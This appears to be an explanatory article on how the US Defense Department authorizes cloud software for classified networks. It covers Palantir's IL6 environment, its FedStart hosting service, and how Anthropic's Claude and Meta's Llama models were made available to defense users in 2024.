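# Commercial language models on classified US military networks through Palantir

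## How the US military decides what software may run on a classified network

In November 2024, Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, became available to US defense users in a classified computing environment. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, most familiar as a chatbot. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces, ran the environment on Amazon Web Services computers. The environment was accredited for data up to the Secret level. Meta opened its Llama models to defense users the same week, and other developers' models followed. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended with Claude's removal from Pentagon use.

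An accreditation, also called an authorization, is a named official's formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system with particular data. The Defense Department developed the procedure for email, databases and web applications, before it had language models to consider. The procedure mostly involves assessing how much harm a leak or failure would do and which safeguards keep the data from people who should not have it.

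### Classification levels and their networks

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts classified information into three levels by the damage its disclosure could do to national security. Disclosing Confidential information, the lowest level, could cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. All other government information is unclassified, though much of it, such as a soldier's medical file, still needs protection. The government uses the term "controlled unclassified information" for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard.

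The Defense Department keeps separate networks for these levels. Its *DISN Connection Process Guide* lists one data service for sensitive unclassified traffic (NIPRNet), one for Secret traffic (SIPRNet) and one for Top Secret. NIPRNet users can reach the internet through gateways that the department controls, but SIPRNet has no such gateway.

Anyone can probe a system that is reachable from the internet, and an intruder who gets in can send stolen data out over the same connection. The department guards against this even on NIPRNet, its unclassified network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's networks and writes its security rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing over a network. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a company with links to both the internet and NIPRNet to show that nobody can use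 its equipment as a back door from one to the other. The rule for Secret data is stricter. The whole service, including the tools the company's own engineers use to manage it, must be a closed, self-contained environment.

The department worries about mistakes as well as attacks. One such mistake is a spill, in which someone puts Secret data on a system not authorized to hold it. On an ordinary server, technicians can remove the disk and wipe it. A cloud service copies data across many machines, often to places that nobody can identify afterwards, and other customers use the same disks. DISA therefore prefers to encrypt everything beforehand and destroy the key after a spill.

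A user on SIPRNet cannot open a software company's website or call a service in the company's ordinary data center. Somebody has to build a second copy of the service inside the closed network, and DISA expects it to match the commercial product exactly or closely.

### FedRAMP and the Impact Levels

A cloud company that wants federal customers normally begins with FedRAMP, the government-wide program for authorizing cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. For most of its history, the program has sorted services into three levels, Low, Moderate and High. The levels come from FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates information by the potential impact on an organization of a loss of confidentiality (the wrong person reads the data), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (its users cannot get at it) (FedRAMP 2017). A service is Low if such a loss would have limited adverse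 effects on an agency's operations, assets or individuals, Moderate if the effects would be serious, and High if they would be severe or catastrophic. Each level has a list of required safeguards, called a baseline, which grows longer from Low to High.

FedRAMP's baselines do not address classified information or the "national security systems" used for intelligence, military command and similar work. The Defense Department therefore has its own scale, the Impact Level, which combines the sensitivity of the data with the potential harm from its loss. The levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6. According to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*, DISA merged Levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4 and kept the remaining numbers to match older documents. Phrases such as "FedRAMP Impact Level 5" mix the two scales, and DISA calls them inaccurate. The January 2025 edition of DISA's guide defines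 the levels as follows.

| Impact Level | FedRAMP baseline it starts from | Data allowed | Separation required | Who may operate the service | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moderate | Public data, and unclassified data that needs only light access control | Nothing beyond FedRAMP Moderate; a public cloud will do | Staff of any nationality, after a basic background check | Internet |
| 4 | Moderate | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports military operations | Strong separation by software from other customers | US citizens, nationals or "US persons", a term that takes in permanent residents | NIPRNet, over a private link |
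| 5 | High | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government, separation by software among federal ones | As for Level 4, with deeper checks for staff who have access to customer data | NIPRNet, over a private link; the service must keep working if the department cuts NIPRNet off from the internet |
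| 6 | High, plus controls for classified information | Classified information up to Secret | Dedicated hardware in a facility approved for classified work, physically separate from customers outside the federal government | US citizens with at least a Secret clearance, at a provider under federal contract | SIPRNet |

FedRAMP Low falls below every level on this scale, since even Level 2 starts from Moderate. The separation rule for Level 5 is less settled than the others. DISA requires physical separation from non-federal customers in one passage but allows separation by software for all the unclassified levels in another. According to a note, the Level 5 rule is under review in coordination with the National Security Agency. Level 6 hardware must be separate from the outside world, but two agencies or two Secret missions may share it, separated only by software.

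The staffing rules at Level 6 cover everyone from engineers to janitors. An engineer whose errors could have government-wide effects needs a Tier 5 investigation, the most thorough kind. Each provider must have at least five people who have passed one, so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government. A janitor with access to the server room needs either an escort or a Tier 3 investigation, the kind used for a Secret clearance.

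The scale ends at Secret. For anything above that, DISA refers readers to the cloud services that the intelligence community has approved for its own use.

Both sets of rules have changed since 2024, FedRAMP's considerably more than the Pentagon's. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a slide presentation on the guide's history, lists the first edition as January 2015. The 2022 edition was the first update in almost five years, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022). In June 2024 DISA reissued the guide as two documents, one for cloud companies and one for the organizations that use them, ExecutiveGov reported. Those rules were in force when Claude arrived that November, and the second release followed on 30 January 2025. DISA may have revised the guide again by late 2026. One part of the companion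 rules, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), had reached its third release by August 2025.

FedRAMP's new rules took effect on July 4, 2026. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, Certification Classes A to D replace the Low, Moderate and High levels, and a service now earns a "certification" instead of an "authorization". FedRAMP says it changed the term because far too many people, inside and outside government, mistook an authorization for an acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government. FedRAMP stops accepting new certifications under the older method on June 11, 2027, and existing ones stay active until at least the end of 2028. On July 30 FedRAMP (2026) was still answering providers' questions about the move daily. Schellman, an assessment firm, notes that the rules include no official conversion table, although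 the classes line up with the old levels in the assurance they expect. A draft from the spring, summarized in Mondaq's *Leveling Up What to Know About the New FedRAMP Incident Response Procedures*, paired Low with Class B, Moderate with C and High with D. DISA's January 2025 edition uses the old names throughout, so both sets of names are in use.

### The steps of an authorization

The department calls its procedure the Risk Management Framework. Suppose an Army logistics office wants a tool to search its supply reports, some of which are classified Secret, and a cloud company offers one.

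The office first categorizes its system by rating the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It uses an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets the rules for such systems. Because some of the reports are Secret, the tool belongs at Impact Level 6, where confidentiality and integrity are both rated high. DISA does not set the availability rating, so an office that cannot tolerate outages has to write an availability requirement into its contract.

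The category determines which security controls, or required safeguards, apply. The controls come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now in its fifth revision. Each has a short code. AU-2 covers the events a system must log, PS-3 covers staff screening, PE-3 covers physical entry to the premises, SC-7 covers defense of the network's boundary, and IR-9 covers the response to a spill. Some controls let the department or the user organization set details, such as how often staff must be rescreened. For Level 6, the department starts with the FedRAMP High baseline and adds its own controls and an "overlay" for classified information. The catalog covers the protection of systems and data, and mostly does not address what a language model writes in reply to a question.

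The cloud company and the office then divide the work of implementing the controls. The department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) makes the company responsible for the physical security of its data centers and for providing secure services. The remaining responsibilities are shared, and the division depends on what the office buys. If the office rents bare computing power, it must secure the operating systems and applications it runs there. If it subscribes to a finished application, the company covers most of the controls, and the office manages its user accounts and its own rules of use. An application can also inherit controls from the platform underneath it, which makes it practical for one company to run its software in another's environment.

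The cloud company next hires a third-party assessment organization, a private firm accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation and approved by FedRAMP. The firm tests the controls and writes a security assessment report. The Cloud Security Control Assessor, a team at DISA, validates the report and writes an overall determination of risk. For a Secret-level service in a company's own building, DISA validates the report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which clears contractors' facilities for classified work. In a military data center, assessors from the military organization concerned do the work. The firm can test against FedRAMP's and the Pentagon's requirements at the same time, and a service that passes at its highest intended Impact Level automatically receives the lower ones.

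An authorizing official, a government official with the power to accept risk for an organization, then reviews the evidence. The official may approve the system, refuse it, or ask for further safeguards first. Approval does not certify that the system is safe. Even DISA does not guarantee that its prescribed settings will make a system "100 percent secure".

Monitoring begins after the signature. The company undergoes a yearly assessment, keeps a schedule for repairing known weaknesses and reports incidents. It must also submit significant changes for review before making them, so that DISA and the organizations using the service can judge whether the changes would weaken security. The company must give six months' notice of a planned sale, because the new owner may alter the risk.

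In September 2025 (September 24, according to The Dallas Express), the Pentagon announced a successor to this framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It has five phases, from design through operations. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* and Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025) both describe it as a replacement, with automated and continuous monitoring instead of periodic checklists. However, in July 2026 the DoD CIO's policy list still included Instruction 8510.01, which establishes the old framework.

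### Provisional authorization and authority to operate

The Army office in the example needs decisions from two different officials, and public discussion often blurs them.

DISA's authorizing official grants the provisional authorization on behalf of the department's chief information officer. The authorization records that a particular cloud service meets a particular Impact Level. It covers only that service, so a company that sells three services needs an authorization for each. DISA describes it as a "provisional or partial" acceptance of risk. It can hardly be a full acceptance, since the official does not yet know what each user organization will do with the service.

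The user organization's own authorizing official, in this case one in the Army, makes that second judgment and grants the authority to operate. The official must use DISA's evidence, assess the office's share of the work, and accept the risk to these supply reports in this use. The official can reject a service that DISA has passed or require extra safeguards in the contract. An authority to operate signed by an Army official covers use only within the Army, so a Navy office that wants the same tool needs its own. However, a service that DISA and the chief information officer designate for the whole department can receive an enterprise authority that every component may adopt. Connecting to SIPRNet requires another approval, which DISA handles separately.

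At Impact Level 2, DISA skips most of this process. It automatically treats a FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization as a provisional authorization, which it can withdraw by memo if the service becomes too risky.

Cloud services often run on other cloud services, as Palantir's environment ran on Amazon's. The hosted service inherits both the compliance and the failures of its host. It still needs its own provisional authorization, because the application must itself meet many of the same controls. If the host later loses its authorization, the hosted service may lose its own as a result.

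### A language model as software to install

A language model consists mainly of its weights, usually many billions of numbers set during training and stored in files that an engineer can copy like any others. To run the model, a separate program loads the weights onto specialized chips, takes in a text and calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It adds that piece to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Users usually reach this program through an application, which combines their question with standing instructions and perhaps passages from the organization's documents, then displays the answer or passes it to other software. None of this requires the internet, so the model can run inside a closed network that has the weights, the program and suitable chips, and its developer cannot reach it from outside. Ordinary use does not change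 the weights, so a Secret report that passes through the model does not become part of it unless somebody trains the model further on that report.

An assessor can examine a language model much like a database, by asking who may log in, where the text goes and what the logs record. DISA's existing rule that a cloud company may use the department's data only as its contract provides also applies. More recently, the department has added AI services to the procedure by name, at least for software development. An instruction in force since September 8, 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, limits the department's components to formally authorized AI services when they develop proprietary software. The supplier must guarantee by contract that government data and prompts will not be used to train public models or models outside the department,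 and software teams must record which models and versions they used.

Getting into the procedure at all is the harder problem for a model developer. Every service at Impact Level 4 or above needs a sponsor inside the department. At Level 6, which covers Secret data, the requirements are circular. Procurement rules generally call for a provisional authorization before a contract is awarded, but a company needs a cleared facility to get that authorization, and it needs a contract involving classified work to get the facility cleared. DISA acknowledges that a company with no such contract cannot be authorized before award. The procurement rules allow a waiver from the chief information officer and exempt private services that run in government facilities. A developer can also run its model in another company's cleared environment. Palantir sells hosting for other companies' software in its accredited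 environment under the name FedStart.

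## How Palantir obtained its authorizations and began lending them to other companies

Palantir had to take its own software through this procedure before it could offer its environment to other companies. The company started in 2003 with software for US counterterrorism work, according to its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*). It now sells four main products. Gotham serves military and intelligence users, Foundry organizes an institution's data, Apollo delivers software updates, and the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects language models to the customer's data. Federal customers can use these products through the Palantir Federal Cloud Service (PFCS), which runs on the computers of larger cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

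### Palantir's own authorizations

Palantir says it received its first FedRAMP authorization in 2019, the year it released PFCS, and reached Impact Level 5 (IL5), for sensitive unclassified data, at the same time. Three years later, on October 10, Palantir (2022) announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had granted PFCS a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6 (IL6), for Secret data. Palantir opened a separate region of its cloud for Secret work. It said only Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also held an IL6 authorization for their cloud services.

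Both dates come from Palantir, not DISA, and the IL5 date is less certain. ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Technologies Receives FedRAMP Accreditation*, a trade report, describes PFCS as designed to achieve the IL5 standards, but a company can design a service for that level well before DISA authorizes it.

Authorization to run on one company's computers does not automatically carry over to another's. In April 2023, Palantir announced that PFCS had gained FedRAMP authorization and accreditation at Levels 4 and 5 on Microsoft Azure, as Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Federal Cloud Services Reaches FedRamp Authorization* (2023) reported.

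Palantir's FedRAMP High authorizations came later still. *Palantir Federal Cloud Service*, an entry in FedRAMP's public catalog, lists a companion service, PFCS Supporting Services, as certified as of November 19, 2024, in Class D, the new name for High. FedRAMP counts six authorizations for it, which it defines as letters in which agencies authorize a service or its use. The main PFCS service has a separate entry on FedRAMP's *Department of Health and Human Services* page. Palantir announced High authorizations for both services and said that together they cover everything it sells, including AIP and FedStart, its hosting service for other companies.

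Palantir reached IL6, which allowed it to hold Secret data for the Pentagon, two years before its FedRAMP authorization rose to High. Both IL5 and IL6 now start from the High baseline, but FedRAMP and DISA make separate decisions, and a provisional authorization from DISA does not raise a service's FedRAMP level.

Palantir has since announced that DISA extended the IL5 and IL6 authorizations to PFCS Forward. This version of PFCS runs on hardware in a customer's own building or in the field, so a military unit does not have to depend on a large commercial data center.

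### What a small company faces on its own

Suppose a company with ten employees sells a chat application that answers questions about an organization's travel rules, and a military command wants to buy it. The command's travel rules and records are sensitive but unclassified, and the command has placed them at IL5.

A company seeking accreditation alone first needs money. *The Future of GovTech* (2023), Palantir's sales brochure for FedStart, lists expenses including consultants and outside auditors, cloud infrastructure, licenses for other companies' software, and engineers to set up and maintain the system. It also counts the hours that engineers spend on compliance tools instead of improving the product, but it gives no amounts for any of these. For a company of ten, the engineers' time may be the hardest of these to bear, because two people working on compliance are a fifth of the staff.

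The work is also slow, although the published estimates come mainly from sellers. According to AWS Marketplace's *Palantir FedStart*, a listing in Amazon's software store, the service can cut the time needed for an authority to operate "from years to months or even weeks." Palantir has a commercial interest in making the ordinary route look slow, and the listing names no company that obtained authorization in either time. As a rough comparison, Palantir by its own account took three years to go from IL5 to IL6, although it already had long experience with defense customers. Some of that time may have gone to other work.

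A company cannot get a government sponsor just by spending money and waiting. During a government shutdown, when FedRAMP's newer route was still in development, FedRAMP described authorization through an agency as "the only path" into the program. The company therefore had to find an agency willing to review a product that the agency could not yet use. An agency in a hurry would more likely choose a product that another agency had already authorized. To sell to the command, the company would also need a sponsor inside the Pentagon.

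The nationality rules at IL5 also limit whom the company can hire to run the service. If the command later wanted to use the application for Secret records, the company would need five people with thorough background investigations to meet the IL6 requirements, which is half of its staff. It would also need a cleared facility, which is hard to get without a classified contract.

Palantir says in its FedStart brochure that some companies decide government business is not worth the trouble. The brochure is meant to sell FedStart, but the requirements make the claim plausible.

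### How FedStart works

Palantir was already offering FedStart by May 8, 2023. On the company's first-quarter earnings call that day, Chief Technology Officer Shyam Sankar told investors that the service could bring start-ups to US government markets "in weeks" (Palantir, *PLTR Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, 2023).

The software vendor first packages its application in containers, which bundle a program with the supporting code it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. The vendor also writes a Helm chart, a set of files that describes which containers to run, how many copies to start and how to connect them. Palantir's environment runs Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program that reads these instructions, starts the containers and restarts any that fail. A vendor that already sells a modern cloud application may have done most of this packaging for its commercial customers.

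Palantir then runs the containers inside PFCS. This puts the application within Palantir's authorization boundary, which contains the hardware, software and services that one authorization covers. Inside the boundary, the vendor can use the safeguards that assessors have already examined. A separate cloud service would need its own provisional authorization.

According to the AWS Marketplace listing, the environment handles encryption that meets the federal standard, logging, user authentication and scanning for known weaknesses. Palantir also prepares compliance documents, talks to government officials about authorization, monitors the system and deals with assessments of its controls. Palantir says in its brochure that FedStart "meets every control for FedRAMP and IL5," but the vendor still has work to do, because some controls depend on the vendor's own code. Others depend on the customer's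 decisions.

Three controls from the federal catalog illustrate the main ways the work might be divided for the travel-rules application, though the exact terms would depend on the contracts.

Physical protection is the simplest control to inherit. Control PE-3 requires guards, locks or similar measures at the entrances to the premises. The vendor has no server room for the command's data, so it inherits this control from Palantir, which inherits it from the cloud company whose building holds the computers. An assessor can rely on the evidence from that building without visiting the vendor's office. If a guard lets an intruder into the server room, the vendor's application is at risk, and the vendor has no way to prevent this.

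Palantir, the command and the vendor share responsibility for user access. Control AC-2 covers the creation, review and removal of accounts. Palantir's environment checks that a person logging in is who they claim to be. The command decides which of its staff should have accounts and must record in the system when someone leaves. The vendor must write the part of the application that separates ordinary travelers from administrators. If a mistake in that code let any traveler open every other traveler's conversations, Palantir's login check would not prevent it, because everyone reading them would have a valid account.

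The vendor remains responsible for flaws in its own code, which fall under control SI-2. Palantir can scan the containers, report any outdated component with a published weakness, and install the repaired version once the vendor supplies it. However, the scan will probably miss the mistake in the conversation screen, because nobody has published it. The vendor's engineers must find and correct the mistake, test the correction, and build a new container.

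None of these three controls determines whether the application gives travelers the right answer about their hotel allowance, so a vendor could meet them all with a chat program that regularly makes up rules.

Nexan Insights' newsletter article *Breaking Down Palantir's FedStart* points out that the command still has to grant its own authority to operate. FedStart gives the command's authorizing official existing evidence to work from.

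Palantir negotiates the price privately. The AWS Marketplace listing gives a price of one dollar a month, but Palantir describes this as a placeholder, and actual fees vary with use. For customers who buy through Microsoft's marketplace, Palantir sets the terms of access in a separate agreement.

FedStart's published levels are FedRAMP High and IL5, and a product running at IL5 is not on a classified network. Google Cloud lists the same two levels for the version it hosts. Palantir's executives have sometimes described the service more broadly. Sankar spoke in 2023 of demand at IL6 as well, and on the earnings call for the fourth quarter of that year, Chief Executive Alex Karp said FedStart could get companies "on to classified networks much quicker," according to Palantir's transcript. Neither executive said in these remarks that DISA had authorized a particular vendor's application at IL6.

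### Faster entry and dependence on Palantir

Supporters point first to speed. Palantir has already paid for the environment and its assessments, and each new vendor can reuse them. Nexan Insights describes this as turning a large upfront expense into a shared running cost. The ten-person company could pay for hosting as its government business grew, instead of financing a complete compliance program before its first sale. Government users would also get a wider choice of software.

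Several companies have joined FedStart. In October 2023 Sparta Science (2023), which sells software for monitoring people's physical readiness, announced that it was joining to operate at IL5. Qdrant, a database company founded in Berlin in 2021, joined when it had raised a little over $9.7 million in seed funding. For a company like Qdrant, Palantir's staff may be as useful as its computers, since Palantir can supply operators who meet the nationality rules. In April 2025 Grafana Labs (2025), whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, reported that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorization and met the IL5 requirements through FedStart.

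These announcements show that companies other than Palantir can use the route, but not how much time it saved, because none of them compares the result with an attempt to get authorized without Palantir. Grafana was already an established company with widely used products by the time it finished the process, so Sparta Science and Qdrant are better examples of small firms gaining entry. However, a company can join FedStart without any agency buying its product or signing an authority to operate for it.

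Critics can object that a vendor avoids getting its own authorization only by becoming dependent on Palantir. Palantir sells its own software to the same agencies, so it may compete with the vendors it hosts. It also sets the terms of access privately. A vendor that fails to renew its contract with Palantir loses access to the environment, and its government customers could lose the application at the same time.

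Karp has openly described the business advantage to investors. He said defense start-ups had attracted about $100 billion, largely from people who thought Palantir was their competitor. He said FedStart had aligned those investors with Palantir, and much of the resistance to the company had been "converted into support for Palantir." Karp offered this as evidence that Palantir and the start-ups could succeed together. His account also suggests that a host can gain considerable influence over companies that need its environment.

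On the same call, Sankar described FedStart as the first product built on Mission Manager, a set of tools meant to let the government combine software from many vendors and control the connections between them. He said this would help the government avoid lock-in, the situation in which a customer cannot easily change suppliers. That may well be true for an agency that wants to replace one vendor's application with another's, but it helps the vendors less, because they all still have to reach an agreement with Palantir.

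A vendor with unclassified civilian customers has alternatives to Palantir. FedRAMP also lists a managed platform from Knox Systems at the High level and a hosting service from Project Hosts. Companies can still seek certification themselves, and FedRAMP has been making that easier. Its catalog now lists certification through the program itself as well as through an agency, so companies no longer need an agency sponsor. By November 2026, FedRAMP counted 557 certified services, including 37 that had come through 20x, its newer and more automated route. That month, it celebrated the first full 20x certification at Class C.

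Vendors have fewer alternatives as the data becomes more sensitive. FedRAMP does not authorize services for Secret data, and a vendor that wants defense customers at IL5 still has to satisfy DISA. Containers and Helm charts are open standards, so a vendor could move its application to another Kubernetes environment fairly easily, but it could not take Palantir's physical security, staff or assessment evidence with it. The new host would need equivalent controls, and the customer's authorizing official would have to consider the new arrangement.

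A separate objection is that this arrangement concentrates risk. When many vendors use the same login system and update process, one weakness in either can affect all of them. Every hosted application also depends on Palantir keeping its authorization.

The usual reply is that a large host can protect these systems better than dozens of small companies could. A single security team can fix a weakness once for everyone, while separate companies might take weeks to notice it. Palantir presents Apollo as a way to manage software even in places with no outside connection. It says Apollo lets it update or change a service in 3.5 minutes on average, and that it now resolves problems in running systems in under five minutes, down from hours.

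This is a reasonable argument for shared hosting, but the figures are Palantir's own and cover only part of the problem. An update that installs in three minutes may fix a weakness that went unnoticed for months. A fast update system can also quickly deliver a faulty change to many customers. The comparison therefore depends on how well Palantir tests changes and separates vendors' applications from one another, as well as how fast it can make repairs. An authorizing official who relies on Palantir for several products needs to consider them together, because they may all fail for the same reason.

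### Offering a model through AIP

Government users can also access a language model as a component of Palantir's own software, AIP, without going through FedStart. In its annual report, Palantir describes AIP as a secure connection to other companies' language models, including commercial and open-source ones.

The user in this case works in a Palantir application. If an analyst asks for a summary of equipment shortages, for example, AIP can pass relevant material from the organization's records to a model and display the answer beside the original data. Customers can also let the model use software tools to carry out tasks. Palantir says that AIP lets them control how people use the models and require human review at chosen points. The model's developer supplies the part that produces the text, while Palantir supplies most of what the analyst sees and the connections to other systems.

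With FedStart, the vendor brings its own application and Palantir mainly hosts it. Anthropic has used both FedStart and AIP. Its Claude models entered AIP at IL6 in November 2024, and in 2025 Palantir announced that the separate Claude chat application would join FedStart at FedRAMP High and IL5. Anthropic's code provides the screens and user permissions in the chat application, while Palantir's largely provides them in AIP. An assessor who had examined Claude in one setting would therefore still have to examine different software in the other.

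## 2024: Claude and Llama reach Palantir's defense customers

On November 7, 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside AIP. Claude would run in Palantir's IL6 environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), through SageMaker, Amazon's service for running machine-learning models. According to Palantir's press release, Claude had become accessible there earlier that month.

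Palantir announced only that Claude was available in its accredited environment. It named no mission, military unit or user. Claude could be available there before any military organization had authorized it for a mission, and even authorization would not mean that anyone was using it.

Its only example of Claude in use came from business. Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that a leading American insurer had automated much of its underwriting with 78 AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) built on AIP and Claude. He said a process that had taken two weeks could now take three hours. These are Palantir's figures, and Sankar did not name the insurer. They are also weak evidence of how useful Claude would be in intelligence work, because an analyst may not learn for months that a summary left out a crucial report, whereas an insurer can compare the agents' decisions with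 those of its own underwriters.

The companies gave only general examples of government uses, such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions. They said officials would keep their authority to decide.

The partnership let Anthropic reach customers with Secret data without first building its own accredited environment. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies which had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage in the rush to sell it AI.

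### Who runs each part of the system

Several organizations had to contribute before an analyst could ask Claude about a Secret report. The table divides the arrangement into four layers.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who runs it | What authorization covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | The building, computers and network, plus the SageMaker service that runs the model | AWS | AWS's own IL6 authorization; Palantir describes SageMaker as accredited |
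| Palantir's platform | AIP, with its logins, logs and connections to the organization's data | Palantir | Palantir's IL6 provisional authorization, which relies partly on safeguards inherited from AWS |
| Model weights | The calculation that turns a question into an answer | Anthropic trains the model, but the installed copy runs on AWS's computers | The companies announced no separate authorization for Claude; it runs under those of its hosts |
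| User's application | The documents, screens and standing instructions for one kind of work | The military organization, or a contractor working for it | The organization's own authority to operate; the companies announced none |

Fortune (2026) describes how such an application can work, using the example of an analyst who wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The application searches a private library of classified reports, indexed by meaning and keyword, then passes what it finds to a commercial language model, which writes the answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. In Palantir's arrangement, AIP would search the library and reach Claude through SageMaker.

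A wrong count could have several causes. The organization may not have loaded the newest report into the library. The search may have missed the report because of a fault in Palantir's software or in how the organization set it up. Or Claude may have received the right report and misread the number. All three mistakes could look the same on the analyst's screen, so an investigator needs a record of which passages the application sent to the model.

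The announcement gave Anthropic no role in running the environment. When Anthropic releases a better model, its commercial customers can switch to it over the internet, but users on the closed Secret network keep the older version until somebody installs the new weights there.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government users

Anthropic had begun adapting its terms to government customers months earlier. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), published on May 10, announced a general rewrite of the company's rules, effective June 6. It covered elections, privacy, children and law enforcement, and did not mention armed forces.

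Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) would have ruled out much military work. It barred customers from using Claude to produce, modify or design weapons. It also barred them from targeting or tracking people without their consent, and gave "battlefield management applications" as an example. Under these rules, a military office could have used Claude to summarize maintenance records, but could hardly have used it to help choose targets.

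The same policy let Anthropic negotiate terms suited to the public mission and legal powers of some government customers, provided it judged the contract's restrictions and the related safeguards adequate. It is unclear when Anthropic added this clause, because the company has also archived a version of the policy with the same effective date that does not contain it.

In June 2024 Anthropic said it had made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work, and in an Amazon marketplace for the intelligence community. It had also written exceptions to its usage policy that let "carefully selected government agencies" use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. This included combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats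 to respond.

The other restrictions remained, so agencies could not use Claude for disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or the design or use of weapons. Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 on its own scale, which requires stricter safeguards for models the company considers more dangerous.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains how the company decides which agencies qualify. It considers whether the model suits the proposed work, what the agency may legally do, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has, and how willing the agency is to keep talking with Anthropic. That willingness matters more on a classified network because Anthropic depends largely on the agency or the host to tell it what users are doing. For ordinary customers, Anthropic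 says its staff will monitor use and may cut off anyone who breaks the rules, but it cannot monitor a closed network the same way.

It is unclear how these terms applied to the November partnership. The published exception covered foreign intelligence analysis, but the partners also offered Claude for "defense operations" and did not publish their contract. A Pentagon planner's use of Claude might have fallen under the general policy, the June exception or a term that Anthropic had negotiated privately. Which of these applied would matter a great deal to a planner whose work involved weapons.

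### Meta's announcement and the rule it set aside

Meta had opened its Llama models to defense users three days before the Palantir announcement, on November 4. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, set out the plan in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He named 14 partner companies:

- cloud and computing companies: AWS, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle
- data and AI companies: Databricks, Palantir, Scale AI and Snowflake
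- consulting firms: Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte
- defense contractors: Anduril, Leidos and Lockheed Martin

Meta's acceptable use policy banned the use of its models for military, warfare and espionage projects, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had approved use by US agencies and contractors despite that policy. Meta also gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*, which cited Bloomberg.

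Clegg suggested that language models could streamline logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defenses, and he said governments should use AI in line with international law. He did not mention the ban or set out the terms of the exception. Anthropic had published a list of what government customers still could not do, but Clegg's announcement had none, so an outsider could not tell from it whether a contractor might use Llama to help design a weapon.

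The announcement came at an awkward time for Meta because Reuters had reported on November 1 that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the reaction among US policymakers. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for a bill that could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing models like Llama.

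This criticism may have affected the timing and message of Meta's offer more than the decision itself. Clegg did argue that American open models served national security, but some of the work had begun well before the Reuters report. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data and sells AI software to the government, had spent about a year on a military version of Llama. According to Engadget, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also told investors the week before the announcement that the company was working to get Llama adopted across the US government. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) placed the offer within the wider dispute over whether companies should release open models at all.

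### Where military users had Llama

Most of the partners' work took place outside classified networks or on networks that Meta did not identify. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. According to Clegg, AWS and Microsoft were hosting Llama on secure clouds for "sensitive data", and IBM was bringing it to national security agencies in data centers that the agencies managed themselves. Sensitive data can be unclassified, as all data at IL5 is. Clegg did not say that Llama was running on classified systems in the agencies' data centers, though those centers might well hold classified data.

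Palantir's part is the least clear, because Clegg listed the company as a partner without describing anything it had done with Llama. Palantir's customers therefore had Meta's permission to use the model, but the announcement did not show that Palantir had installed it at IL6.

Lockheed Martin (2024) reported the largest number of users. More than 40,000 of its US employees were already using LMText Navigator, which incorporated Llama and processed large quantities of data on the company's own premises. The contractor's staff used it to write code, analyze data and run the business, so the figure is evidence of use in the defense industry rather than by the armed forces.

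The best evidence of Llama on classified networks comes from Scale AI. On November 4, it announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 available only through Donovan, Scale AI's platform for government customers. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery, told a reporter that some users in combatant commands (the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or type of operation) and other military groups could already use it "on certain networks," but he would not name the networks or the units. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) described these users as experimenting with the model in multiple classified environments.

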